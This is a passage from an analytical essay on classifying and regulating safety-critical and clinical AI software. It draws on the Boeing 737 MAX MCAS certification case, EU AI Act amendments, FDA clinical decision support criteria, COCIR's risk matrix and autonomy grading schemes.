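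The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, which affected how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, Boeing added MCAS partly to meet a rule that the controls must not feel lighter as an aircraft nears a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like the older model that pilots would need no simulator training. Two sensors measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor's reading was too high in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS turned the stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

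Boeing rated an unintended activation as "major", one step above "minor". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the company's reasons. Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls, and that they could level the aircraft without unusual skill or strength. If the nose kept going down, they would recognise a "runaway stabiliser", a known fault, and follow the procedure for it. These assumptions were consistent with Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

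KNKT puts the assumed response time at three seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, puts it at four, perhaps because that includes a second for noticing the problem. The report also cites an international review by aviation authorities, which found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on these times.

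Boeing tested the failure on pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly instead of feeding MCAS a false sensor reading, so the pilots faced one fairly clear problem. On the accident flights, the faulty reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced messages that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses.

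#### The 2016 redesign

At first MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, and in March 2016 two leaders of the programme approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at those speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. On the same day, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

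Boeing seems to have reconsidered the rating without fully testing the change that made a review necessary. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator after the change and that the rating stayed the same. But KNKT found that Boeing had considered a movement of 2.5 degrees and never simulated it, and that the simulator tests had stopped at 0.6 degrees. These accounts could both be true if the pilots flew the new version without letting it run to its limit. The international review also found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans and preliminary safety assessment to describe the wider speed range.

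Boeing also had warnings that the rating was wrong. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents for years but never gave it to the FAA, because no specific rule required it to. In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 another engineer wrote that a pilot might fight MCAS and gradually put the aircraft badly out of trim, but did not consider this a safety issue. KNKT reports that Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that the pilots would cancel each one.

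#### What the rating allowed

Because the rating was "major", Boeing did not have to do two more rigorous analyses. One starts with each part and follows the effects of its failure, and the other starts with an accident and works back to its possible causes. KNKT believes that the first analysis would have revealed how much depended on one sensor. The rating also did not require Boeing to connect MCAS to the aircraft's second sensor.

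By a rough calculation, that one word determined whether the sensor was reliable enough. Boeing told investigators of 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly caused by failures of this type of sensor, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, or about one in 10 million hours. By the usual limits, a sensor that fails this often is a hundred times more reliable than required if its failure is "major", roughly reliable enough if it is "hazardous", and a hundred times too unreliable if it is "catastrophic". FAA guidance also states that no single failure should lead to catastrophe.

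Boeing had built a more cautious version of MCAS for a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, had less power and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could deactivate it by pulling back on the stick.

#### Three crews

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand why their aircraft kept pushing its nose down. They cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. A different crew flew the same aircraft the next day. The captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of MCAS first activating, as Boeing had expected, but he did not use the trim switches until it had run for ten seconds. MCAS activated more than 20 times. By the end the first officer was pulling with 103 pounds of force, above the 75 pounds that certification rules allow even for short periods. He could not hold the aircraft up, and all 189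 people on board died.

In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew identified the right switches and appears to have cut power to the electric trim, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. Based on the flight data, the crew appears to have turned the power back on later. MCAS activated again, and 157 people died.

The rating was not the only cause. KNKT listed nine factors in the Lion Air crash, and Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes a KNKT investigator as saying that they "have to happen together". For example, a mechanic had fitted a misaligned sensor, and the two pilots coordinated poorly. Three flights are also too few to calculate a catch rate, but none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. KNKT found a similar weakness in Boeing's separate analysis of a double sensor failure, in which one sensor stops working and the other then gives false readings.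 Boeing considered the effect "hazardous" only until the pilots recognised and dealt with the problem. KNKT concluded that the effect should have stayed "hazardous", because pilots had no training or guidance for that situation.

Multiplying the probability of a fault by the probability that people fail to correct it also works only if the two are independent, or if the analyst allows for the connection. On the MAX, one bad sensor both triggered MCAS and set off the alarms that made the problem hard to diagnose. Similarly, on a chaotic night in a hospital ward, staff may enter blood pressures late, which makes the software miss a case, and they may also be too busy to notice the patient.

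A failure-based method must make assumptions about how people will respond, but a regulator can demand evidence for those assumptions. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots' responses and require manufacturers to use them. The sepsis company could similarly test nurses on a busy simulated shift, with missing data and other alarms, and count how many failures they catch.

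### Does everything become safety-critical?

The obvious objection to this view is that almost any tool can contribute to a death. A program that plans nurses' shifts could leave a ward short of staff on the night a patient develops sepsis. A faulty printer could delay a test result. If a possible link to harm were enough to require strict oversight, the shift planner would need the same checks as a pacemaker, leaving inspectors less time to check pacemakers.

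EU lawmakers shared this concern when they narrowed the definition of "safety component", and some lawyers who advise companies welcomed the change. The law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), treats it as an important clarification. It compares AI that saves energy in a factory, where a failure may only waste power, with AI that detects overheating and shuts a machine down. But the example also shows that a failure test can exclude many harmless tools without a separate exemption.

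One reply to the harder cases is that an analyst need only follow chains of events that a competent person could foresee. This excludes freak accidents but does not settle who decides which risks to take seriously. Boeing's staff, for example, had foreseen both the single faulty sensor and the repeated activations, but dismissed them.

Another way to decide whether a function is safety-critical is by causal distance, the number of steps between an error and the harm. Before a mistake in a shift plan harms a patient, a manager can notice the gap, a nurse can call for help and a doctor can make an extra round. A pump that delivers ten times the right dose leaves almost no time for anyone to step in. The number of steps is a useful guide only if each gives people a real and separate chance to stop the harm. MCAS had several apparent safeguards between the sensor and the crash, but one fault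 weakened most of them at once.

Regulators can also set probability thresholds and make them stricter as the harm gets worse. Under the US aviation rule that KNKT quotes, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable", while one that only makes the crew's job harder must be "improbable". This answers the objection well for parts such as valves, whose failure rates engineers can measure. Software failure rates are harder to measure, so IEC 62304 assumes that software will fail. Whether the total risk stays under the threshold then depends on what happens after the failure. For an assistive tool, the most important later step is usually a person noticing the error.

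The harm from over-inclusion also depends on the duties that inclusion brings. In aviation, a function that moves up one level faces somewhat stricter requirements. Under the AI Act, a system is either high-risk or not, so a borderline product can go from few duties to all of them at once. Germany raised a related complaint in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a collection of governments' comments on the draft amendment. It wanted to spare companies duties unrelated to the actual risks of their systems, and proposed exempting them from managing risks to fundamental rights that a product's intended purpose plainly does not affect. Germany did not make this argument about the definition of "safety component", but lawmakers could address over-inclusion in a similar way, by keeping a broad failure test and matching the duties more closely to the danger.

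Critics of the narrower definition worry instead that risky systems will escape it. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi), Amnesty International and other campaign groups, calls the clause on failure an important safeguard. But the groups warn that companies could still present risky systems as tools for optimisation or efficiency, and that the law becomes less predictable the more it relies on such descriptions.

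Something similar happened with MCAS, even though aviation rates systems by the consequences of failure. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to tell outsiders that it was an addition to an existing function called Speed Trim. They worried that emphasising a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. MCAS technically extended Speed Trim, and Boeing gave the FAA information about it, some of which called it new, but it still received less attention than it needed. In 2019 the committee's chair asked the acting head of the FAA whether MCAS was safety-critical, and he said it seemed so to him.

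The critics' concern therefore seems justified, although the failure clause, as written, addresses much of it. The clause is weakest where a company believes that its users will catch the errors. Boeing based its rating on such a belief. A company that expects nurses to catch its sepsis module's errors could conclude in good faith that a failure "would" not endanger anyone.

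## The view that a professional's ability to check the output should decide

Boeing relied on pilots to correct MCAS without establishing that they could. Supporters of a third view would set lower requirements for an assistive tool only if a trained professional can independently judge the basis for its recommendations, and so stop most errors before they reach a patient.

Medical handbooks show the appeal of this view. A misprinted dose could kill someone, yet regulators do not inspect handbooks as medical devices. The doctor who looks up the dose is trained to notice an absurd one, could lose their licence over a mistake, and has met the patient, which the handbook's editor has not. It seems reasonable to treat software that looks up the same dose and shows its source the same way. The comparison fails if the software gives only a number and the doctor can't tell where it came from.

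### The four criteria in US law

In December 2016 the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some clinical decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. Software that qualifies has no risk class and needs no clearance or approval. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, interprets the Act's four criteria. A function must meet all of them:

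1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about an individual patient.

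The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A single blood sugar result from a laboratory is medical information, but the readings of a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. Software that reads a mammogram is a device however well it explains its output, but software that works from the radiologist's written report may not be regulated. Using a written report also makes the fourth criterion easier to meet, since a doctor can compare a recommendation with a report more easily than with thousands of sensor readings. Software that advises patients, who usually lack the training to check it, fails the third criterion.

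All four criteria depend on what the maker intends. The fourth requires the maker to design the software for independent review, so software can meet it even if no doctor ever does a review. The US rule therefore shares a weakness with classification by stated purpose, although the FDA considers the software's design and labelling as well as the maker's claims.

Congress also kept safeguards based on the consequences of failure. The exclusion does not cover software that meets the legal test for class III. After notice and a comment period, the health secretary can also bring a function back under device law by finding it reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

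### What the fourth criterion asks for

The FDA's guidance is not binding, and a maker can choose another method if it enables independent review. The agency recommends that the software or its labelling cover:

- the intended use, users and patients;
- the inputs, including how staff should obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be;
- the method, in plain language, such as a combined analysis of clinical studies, a panel of experts or machine learning;
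- the data behind the method, so that a professional can judge whether the patients resemble their own and whether the developers kept development and test data separate;
- the results of validation studies, including groups of patients on whom the software is untested or performs unevenly;
- the relevant facts about the individual patient, and what is unknown, such as a missing or corrupted test result.

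The last item differs from the rest because a manual can't supply it. The software has to produce it afresh for each patient.

One tool that passes in the FDA's examples lists treatment options for kidney failure. It names the practice guidelines it applies, shows how the patient's details match their criteria, and indicates whether any expected information was missing. A doctor could repeat the process with the guidelines and the patient's record.

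A tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails this test, although its maker developed it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The tool works from written findings, its use isn't urgent, and the doctor has enough time and training to check its suggestions. But the maker doesn't adequately disclose which information the tool takes from the record. The maker also leaves out details such as how the cases were distributed across the sites and whether the test data were independent, so the doctor can't judge whether the results apply elsewhere. Nor can the doctor see which variables most influenced the recommendation. A better manual could probably fix the first two problems, but the third may require a different product.

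*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), by two lawyers who advise device companies, describes the disclosures that the FDA seemed to expect in 2022 as virtually impossible to provide. The lawyers think the new version asks for less detail. It calls for a summary suited to the user, with the information most relevant to the decision first and more available on request. They welcome this for companies with complex or secret algorithms, but a summary also leaves the most unexplained for those companies' products.

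### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

The FDA considers that a function meant for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion even with full disclosure, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. The agency adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently.

The FDA has changed where urgency fits in its criteria. Its 2019 draft borrowed the distinction between informing and driving care from the IMDRF's N12 framework, but Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) explains that the agency dropped it in 2022. Instead, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) held that a function failed the third criterion if it supported urgent decisions or gave a specific output rather than a list of options. The agency reasoned that a doctor who sees a single answer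 is more likely to accept it without considering other information.

Developers objected that sometimes only one treatment is right. According to the law firm Covington, the 2022 rule seemed to require them to offer a list of treatments anyway, which made it hard to follow both the FDA and good clinical practice.

In January 2026 the FDA partly relaxed its policy. Software that gives one specific recommendation still fails the third criterion, but if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. This is known as enforcement discretion. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a client note from the law firm Cooley, treats such software as potentially outside the device definition, which overstates the change. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can withdraw its discretion but not an exemption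 that Congress wrote into the statute.

The FDA also deleted its statement that a risk score for a specific disease always fails the third criterion, and it moved its discussion of urgency to the fourth. It issued the revision on 6 January without public consultation, then reissued it on 29 January to remove leftover references to urgency under the third criterion.

The FDA shows the new line most clearly in a set of paired examples, where it changes one detail of a function. At a town hall for industry in March, officials explained which criterion the altered versions fail (transcript: FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

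| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The altered version is a regulated device | Criterion it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | 4 |
| The same | Also uses genetic variants with no established relevance | 1 and 2 |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | 4 |
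| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | 1 |
| Drafts a summary and a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image | 1 |
| The same | Relies on information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources | 2 |

An AI function that predicts a patient's long-term risk and one that warns about the next 24 hours could have identical inputs, methods and disclosure. A doctor who learns that a patient's long-term risk is raised can read about the model, repeat the blood test and discuss treatment next week. If the warning concerns the next 24 hours, the doctor may have to act before doing any of this.

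The pair doesn't show where the line falls between "future" and "24 hours". Officials said at the town hall that some functions that predict harm within 24 hours could still meet the fourth criterion. The deciding factor therefore seems to be how soon the professional must decide, which can differ from how soon the harm would occur. Covington notes that the FDA has defined neither "time critical" nor "clinically appropriate". The agency also treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings as time-critical, without giving a time limit.

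Urgency is an imperfect guide to whether a professional has time to check the output. A family doctor with ten minutes per patient may have less time to study a long-term risk score than a hospital team has for a 24-hour one. The FDA's examples of acceptable software simply state that the professional should have sufficient time and training.

### How the sepsis software fares

The FDA's list of devices includes software that detects a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a professional. The version of the hypothetical sepsis software that interrupts staff therefore fails the third and fourth criteria. It may also fail the first, because the FDA treats hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern, though pulse readings that nurses take on their rounds might count as separate measurements.

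If the company removed the alarm and showed only a coloured mark, the software would probably still fail the fourth criterion. The company could point out that, according to officials at the town hall, an acute-care setting does not by itself make software a device, and a single risk score can qualify for enforcement discretion. But a patient with sepsis still needs treatment within hours, so staff who notice the mark have little more time to review its basis than staff who hear an alarm. A version that only displays blood results in a chart falls under separate exclusions for software that makes no recommendation.

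Whether device law covers software can depend on how soon someone must act on its output, as well as on the disease. For example, people without a spleen have a higher risk of sepsis, but software that reminded their doctor about vaccinations, following a practice guideline, could fall outside device law because nobody would have to act on the reminder right away.

The wording of the company's manual therefore matters less here than in the N12 matrix, but the stakes are higher. In the US, the company either makes a regulated device or avoids device law altogether, whereas in Europe a product that drops one risk class often still needs a notified body.

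Some companies do not want the exemption. Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis detection software, found the clarity of the 2022 guidance helpful, according to MedTech Dive. A company prepared to seek clearance may benefit when its competitors must seek it too.

### Does the FDA have evidence for its concern?

The FDA cites one source for its statements about automation bias, a 2004 paper by M. L. Cummings for a conference on intelligent systems in aerospace. Cooley objects that the paper predates the widespread use of smartphones, and argues that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work.

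The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, had already asked the FDA to withdraw the 2022 guidance. RAPS's *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* describes the group's argument that the agency was breaching the Cures Act and exceeding its authority by regulating clinical practice. The coalition wanted the FDA to accept single recommendations and to stop treating software as a device merely because a decision was urgent. In 2026 the FDA granted much of the request on single recommendations but did not change its position on urgency.

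In April 2024 Bill Cassidy, then the senior Republican on the US Senate's health committee, asked the FDA what evidence on automation bias it had reviewed and whether any reports of patient harm supported its concern (Senate HELP Committee, 2024). His letter also accused the agency of extending its authority without showing that these tools were reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, which is the test Congress set for bringing exempt software back under device law.

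The critics are right that one aerospace paper is weak support for a rule that covers all urgent decision support, and the FDA kept it as the only reference after years of complaints. But the lack of other citations does not prove that automation bias is rare among doctors. The evidence on how common it is comes from experiments, which the agency could have cited.

The rule on urgency can also be justified without a theory of bias. If a doctor has no time to review the basis of a recommendation, the software has not enabled them to review it. To keep the rule strict on these grounds, the FDA would need evidence of how long a review takes and how much time doctors have, but it cites none. It also cited no evidence when it loosened its rules by dropping its 2022 warning that people accept single answers too readily.

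### COCIR's proposal for Europe

In April 2026 COCIR, the European trade association for medical imaging and health IT, proposed using professional oversight to set risk classes. Its version of Rule 11 would keep the distinction between critical, serious and non-serious situations but drop the one between informing and driving care. The resulting matrix, from COCIR, is:

| | Critical | Serious | Non-serious |
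|---|---|---|---|
| Without professional oversight | III | IIb | I |
| With professional oversight | IIa | IIa | I |

Software that lets patients check for melanoma with a phone, for example, would be in class III without a professional's oversight and in class IIa with it. COCIR would prefer a simpler matrix with no class III, which would put all critical or serious uses without oversight in class IIb. It argues that software usually causes harm indirectly, and says the EU's device database lists only three class III software products, all for programming implanted nerve stimulators.

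COCIR shares the concern that makers can get software classed as "inform" through careful drafting. It considers the ambiguity tolerable while both kinds of software usually go to a notified body, but not if the word decides whether a product stays in class I. An authority can audit oversight, by contrast, by asking whether a qualified professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it, whether that person can reject it, and whether the review is clinically meaningful or a formality.

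These questions are better than asking whether software "drives" care, because someone could answer them by watching a ward. But COCIR's draft rule covers output "intended to be used" with or without oversight, and a maker can write "for use under professional oversight" as easily as "informs". An auditor could check whether the product has a button for rejecting recommendations. But whether doctors use it depends on the hospital, and no hospital has the product yet when the maker chooses its class.

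COCIR also defines oversight broadly. A doctor who must accept or reject every dose is "in the loop". A doctor who approves no individual outputs but monitors performance over time, for example on a dashboard that shows declining accuracy, is "on the loop". Either arrangement could move critical software from class III to IIa. A doctor may learn from a dashboard that the sepsis software has missed more cases since March, but too late to help the patients in those cases. COCIR requires oversight to be "real and effective, not merely nominal or retrospective", which might exclude monitoring by dashboard, but its own example makes that uncertain.

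COCIR places sepsis prediction for professionals in class IIa, so all three of the sepsis company's draft sentences would lead to that class. The company would no longer gain from careful wording, but only because every version would get the lowest class that any of them gets under the Commission's rewrite.

COCIR and the FDA also treat urgency in opposite ways. The FDA is more doubtful that anyone can review the software's reasoning when a decision is critical and urgent. In COCIR's matrix, oversight lowers the class most in the critical column, where time is often shortest. But a wrong assumption about oversight is less risky under COCIR's scheme, because class IIa software still undergoes outside checks that exempt US software does not.

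#### What the regulators' forum says about oversight

COCIR presents its matrix as following N81, the newer document from the international regulators' forum (IMDRF, *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*, 2025), but N81 gives it less support than COCIR suggests. N81 does not offer guidance on classification. It also advises regulators to categorise software by its risk before safeguards, not by the "residual" risk that remains afterwards, whereas COCIR defends oversight precisely because it reflects residual risk.

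COCIR could reply that a professional's role is part of the intended use, not a safeguard added later. N81 partly supports this. It suggests that makers consider whether a health professional is in the loop, whether the user has time to review the basis for the output, and whether the software lets less specialised people take over a task. A regulator could take these factors into account without assuming that the professional's review will work.

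N81 also warns that having a trained user does not always reduce the hazards. It compares two programs that show trends in heart data, one for patients alone and one for patients and their clinicians. In the second, the clinician brings expertise, but the program has to communicate clearly with two very different groups.

### From disclosure to an actual check

A company can disclose the basis of a recommendation, but the professional may lack the time or skill to assess it, or may have both and still not check. The sepsis company might publish an excellent description of its validation study, but a nurse with twelve patients cannot assess it at three in the morning. The doctor on the day shift could, but may see no reason to after fifty sensible scores in a row.

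Suppose the explanation would expose 80% of wrong outputs to anyone who examined it. Staff have the time and skill to examine it in half of cases, and they do so in half of those. This review would then catch 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, of wrong outputs. A perfect explanation would raise that only to 25%, whereas staff who examined every explanation they could would catch 40%. These figures are invented, and they leave out errors that staff catch in other ways, such as by examining the patient. They also assume that staff are no more likely to check a wrong output than a right one.

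The FDA gives detailed advice on disclosure. It addresses time and skill in less detail, by excluding urgent uses and asking makers to identify the intended user. It doesn't require proof that professionals check the output. The FDA says in its guidance that some developers may need usability tests, but when asked at the town hall what such tests should show, it had no specific recommendations. It may ask for test results if it doubts that a product meets the fourth criterion.

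Longer explanations can reduce checking because busy people skip them. The FDA's advice to avoid information overload is therefore sensible, but a short summary can omit the detail that would have made a doctor suspicious.

Missed cases are even harder to check. The Cures Act refers to the basis for a recommendation, but software that misses a patient may make no recommendation. In N81, IMDRF describes software that searches records for signs of prediabetes and shows doctors only the patients above a threshold, so possibly nobody makes a decision about the others. IMDRF considers the risk fairly low because prediabetes isn't urgent and routine care offers other chances to find it. With sepsis, there may be no later chance. The company could show a score for every patient so that staff could question a low one, but they would then have many more scores to review, and most would be correct.

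### What is the basis of a neural network's answer?

When software matches a patient to a guideline, the professional can find the guideline, check the facts and repeat the reasoning. A neural network instead computes a score from its inputs using a very large number of numerical weights set during training. The professional has no rule to look up and would learn nothing useful from the weights even if they were published.

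The maker can still disclose information such as the training data, the test results and each patient's inputs, and can estimate which inputs influenced the score most. For images, some software produces saliency maps, which highlight the areas that affected the result. N81 classes such software as only partly explained. A map may show that the network relied on the right part of a scan, but not whether the result is correct. The sepsis software might report that a rising pulse and low blood pressure raised the score. This helps a doctor who knows that the patient has just come back from physiotherapy or that the blood pressure cuff was loose. It helps less if the score depends on a combination of forty values that no doctor would recognise.

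The FDA's guidance mentions AI only in a list of methods. At the town hall, an official said that software with a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it enables independent review, but did not say what that would involve.

A language model can write out its reasons and cite a guideline, but it generates this explanation as well as the answer, and the explanation need not describe the computation that led to the answer. If the "basis" the law requires is the process that actually produced a recommendation, hardly any neural network could meet the fourth criterion. Some could if it is a justification that the professional can verify independently. For example, a doctor can open the cited guideline and confirm the patient's kidney function without knowing how the model works.

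The second meaning fits the purpose of the law better, because a doctor who confirms the justification is no longer relying primarily on the software. The FDA's emphasis on accepted sources also supports this reading. Checking the justification can expose a false statement or a misquoted guideline, but a doctor who reads only the model's reasons may not notice an allergy or an alternative diagnosis that the model left out.

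A professional's check also works only where there is something independent to consult. Sepsis software may be most valuable when it finds a pattern that no guideline describes, hours before a doctor would suspect anything. The doctor can then judge it only by its record in tests. In much the same way, doctors can rely on a potassium result without checking the chemistry because other people have tested the method. But US law regulates laboratory tests as devices, and the FDA also counts software that works out a potassium level from the raw signal as a device. If doctors must trust sepsis software in the same way, that is a reason for the regulator to check it.

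## The view that autonomy and consequence should be graded together

Supporters of the fourth view would set the amount of checking by both how far a function acts without a person's approval and how much harm a wrong output could do. Most people would want a regulator to look harder at the method behind a potassium result if it changed the rate of a patient's drip by itself than if it stayed on a screen until a doctor read it, and the view builds on that intuition.

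Autonomy and consequence can each mislead when used alone. A thermostat in a waiting room is fully autonomous but can hardly hurt anyone, while a program that only suggests an insulin dose can contribute to a death. A regulator who used both measures would keep the strictest checks for functions that rank high on both and could relax them for functions that rank high on only one, though the difficult part is deciding how much to relax them.

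### Scales of autonomy

The scales come from research on how people work with machines. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The hypothetical sepsis software automates acquisition and analysis almost completely, since it collects the readings and calculates the score without help. In its basic version, it leaves deciding and acting to the staff.

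The scale for the decision stage has ten levels. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, at level 6 it allows the person a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The seemingly small step from level 5 to level 6 means that when a busy doctor does nothing, the order goes through instead of stopping.

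Parasuraman and his colleagues judged a design mainly by its effect on the people using it, including their workload, alertness and skills, and did not treat any level of automation as good or bad in itself. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision were secondary criteria. So they already weighed autonomy against consequences, but they gave no formula for combining the two.

Medicine has its own scale, designed for billing. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use to charge for their work, and in 2022 it introduced three categories for AI. Assistive software detects relevant data without analysing it or drawing conclusions. Augmentative software analyses or measures data to produce something clinically meaningful, which a doctor must still interpret. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor taking part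 at the time.

The AMA divides the autonomous category into three levels. At level I, the software offers a diagnosis or treatment options, and a doctor must act to put them into effect. At level II, it starts the process but alerts the doctor, who can override it. At level III, it starts managing the patient, and the doctor must take the initiative to contest that.

The AMA therefore uses "assistive" much more narrowly than most companies do. A level I product gives advice that a doctor is free to ignore, and its maker would probably sell it as an assistant. The scale also doesn't measure harm, so software that measures a mole and software that measures a bleed in the brain can both be augmentative. That hardly matters for billing, but a regulator would need a separate measure of harm.

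### A military grid

Engineers who build weapons and vehicles for the US armed forces already grade autonomy and consequence together. The Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012, amended 2023), assesses hardware by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. Because software's failure rate is hard to predict from past data, the standard replaces probability with the amount of control the software has. This gives the software an index from 1 (most demanding) to 5.

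| Control the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: it controls equipment, and nothing can step in to prevent an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to step in, or an operator must act at once on what it displays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant: a person or another system must complete its commands, or it informs critical decisions, and there are several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
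| Influential: it informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A catastrophic accident involves a death or permanent total disability, and a marginal one makes someone miss at least a day of work. At index 1, developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they can also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no further analysis or testing. If developers skip the work for index 1, the standard requires them to record the software's contribution to risk as high, and a senior official must decide whether to accept that risk.

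The sepsis software that interrupts staff belongs in the catastrophic column because a missed case can end in death. It fits the semi-autonomous row fairly well, since that row includes software that displays safety information on which an operator must act immediately, if a fault or delay would let the accident happen. The correct index is therefore 1, the same as for software that controls a weapon with no chance for anyone to intervene, even though the sepsis software controls no equipment and its maker calls it an aid, which would suggest the "influential" row and index 3.

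The European Commission's draft guidelines left open how much influence advice has over a hazard. Under the military grid, advice can count as control when someone has to act on it at once. The code analysis that the grid requires suits AI less well. Developers can learn a lot by reading the code of an ordinary program, but a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, so a regulator who borrowed the grid would need to replace code analysis with another demanding task.

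### The FDA's two axes

A similar grid for medicine appears in the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026. It concerns devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, describes a horizontal axis for the function's activity and a vertical axis for the consequences of a wrong output, from limited to severe. A client alert from a law firm, Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), lists the four positions on the activity axis:

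- Informational and non-directive, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event.
- Informational and action-directing, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- Action-taking under a health professional's supervision.
- Action-taking and fully autonomous.

Taking action includes assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug or starting a set of clinical orders.

The examples show how much the vertical axis can change the result. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin, ranks high, although it is also only information. The insulin example avoids the weakness in N12's treatment of insulin calculators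 because the FDA's axis measures the harm from relying on a wrong output, not how ill the patient was beforehand.

Two autonomous functions can also differ in risk. An AI that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because that treatment can cause bleeding in the brain. Someone has already confirmed the strep diagnosis, so the AI has less to get wrong than if it prescribed for any sore throat.

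A maker can't change its product's position on the activity axis much by rewording the output. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the FDA sees directiveness as a possible continuum. An output may become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should", and a conversation may become more directive as it goes on. Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an output that directs action any less directive. For someone with chest pain, the phrase could do harm if it leads them to book an appointment when they should call an ambulance.

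The FDA is also considering whether tools for patients carry more risk than tools for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. It asks a similar question about generalists who use a tool in a specialist's field. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency says this concern appears consistent with the independent-review criterion for decision support, although the two frameworks do not match exactly.

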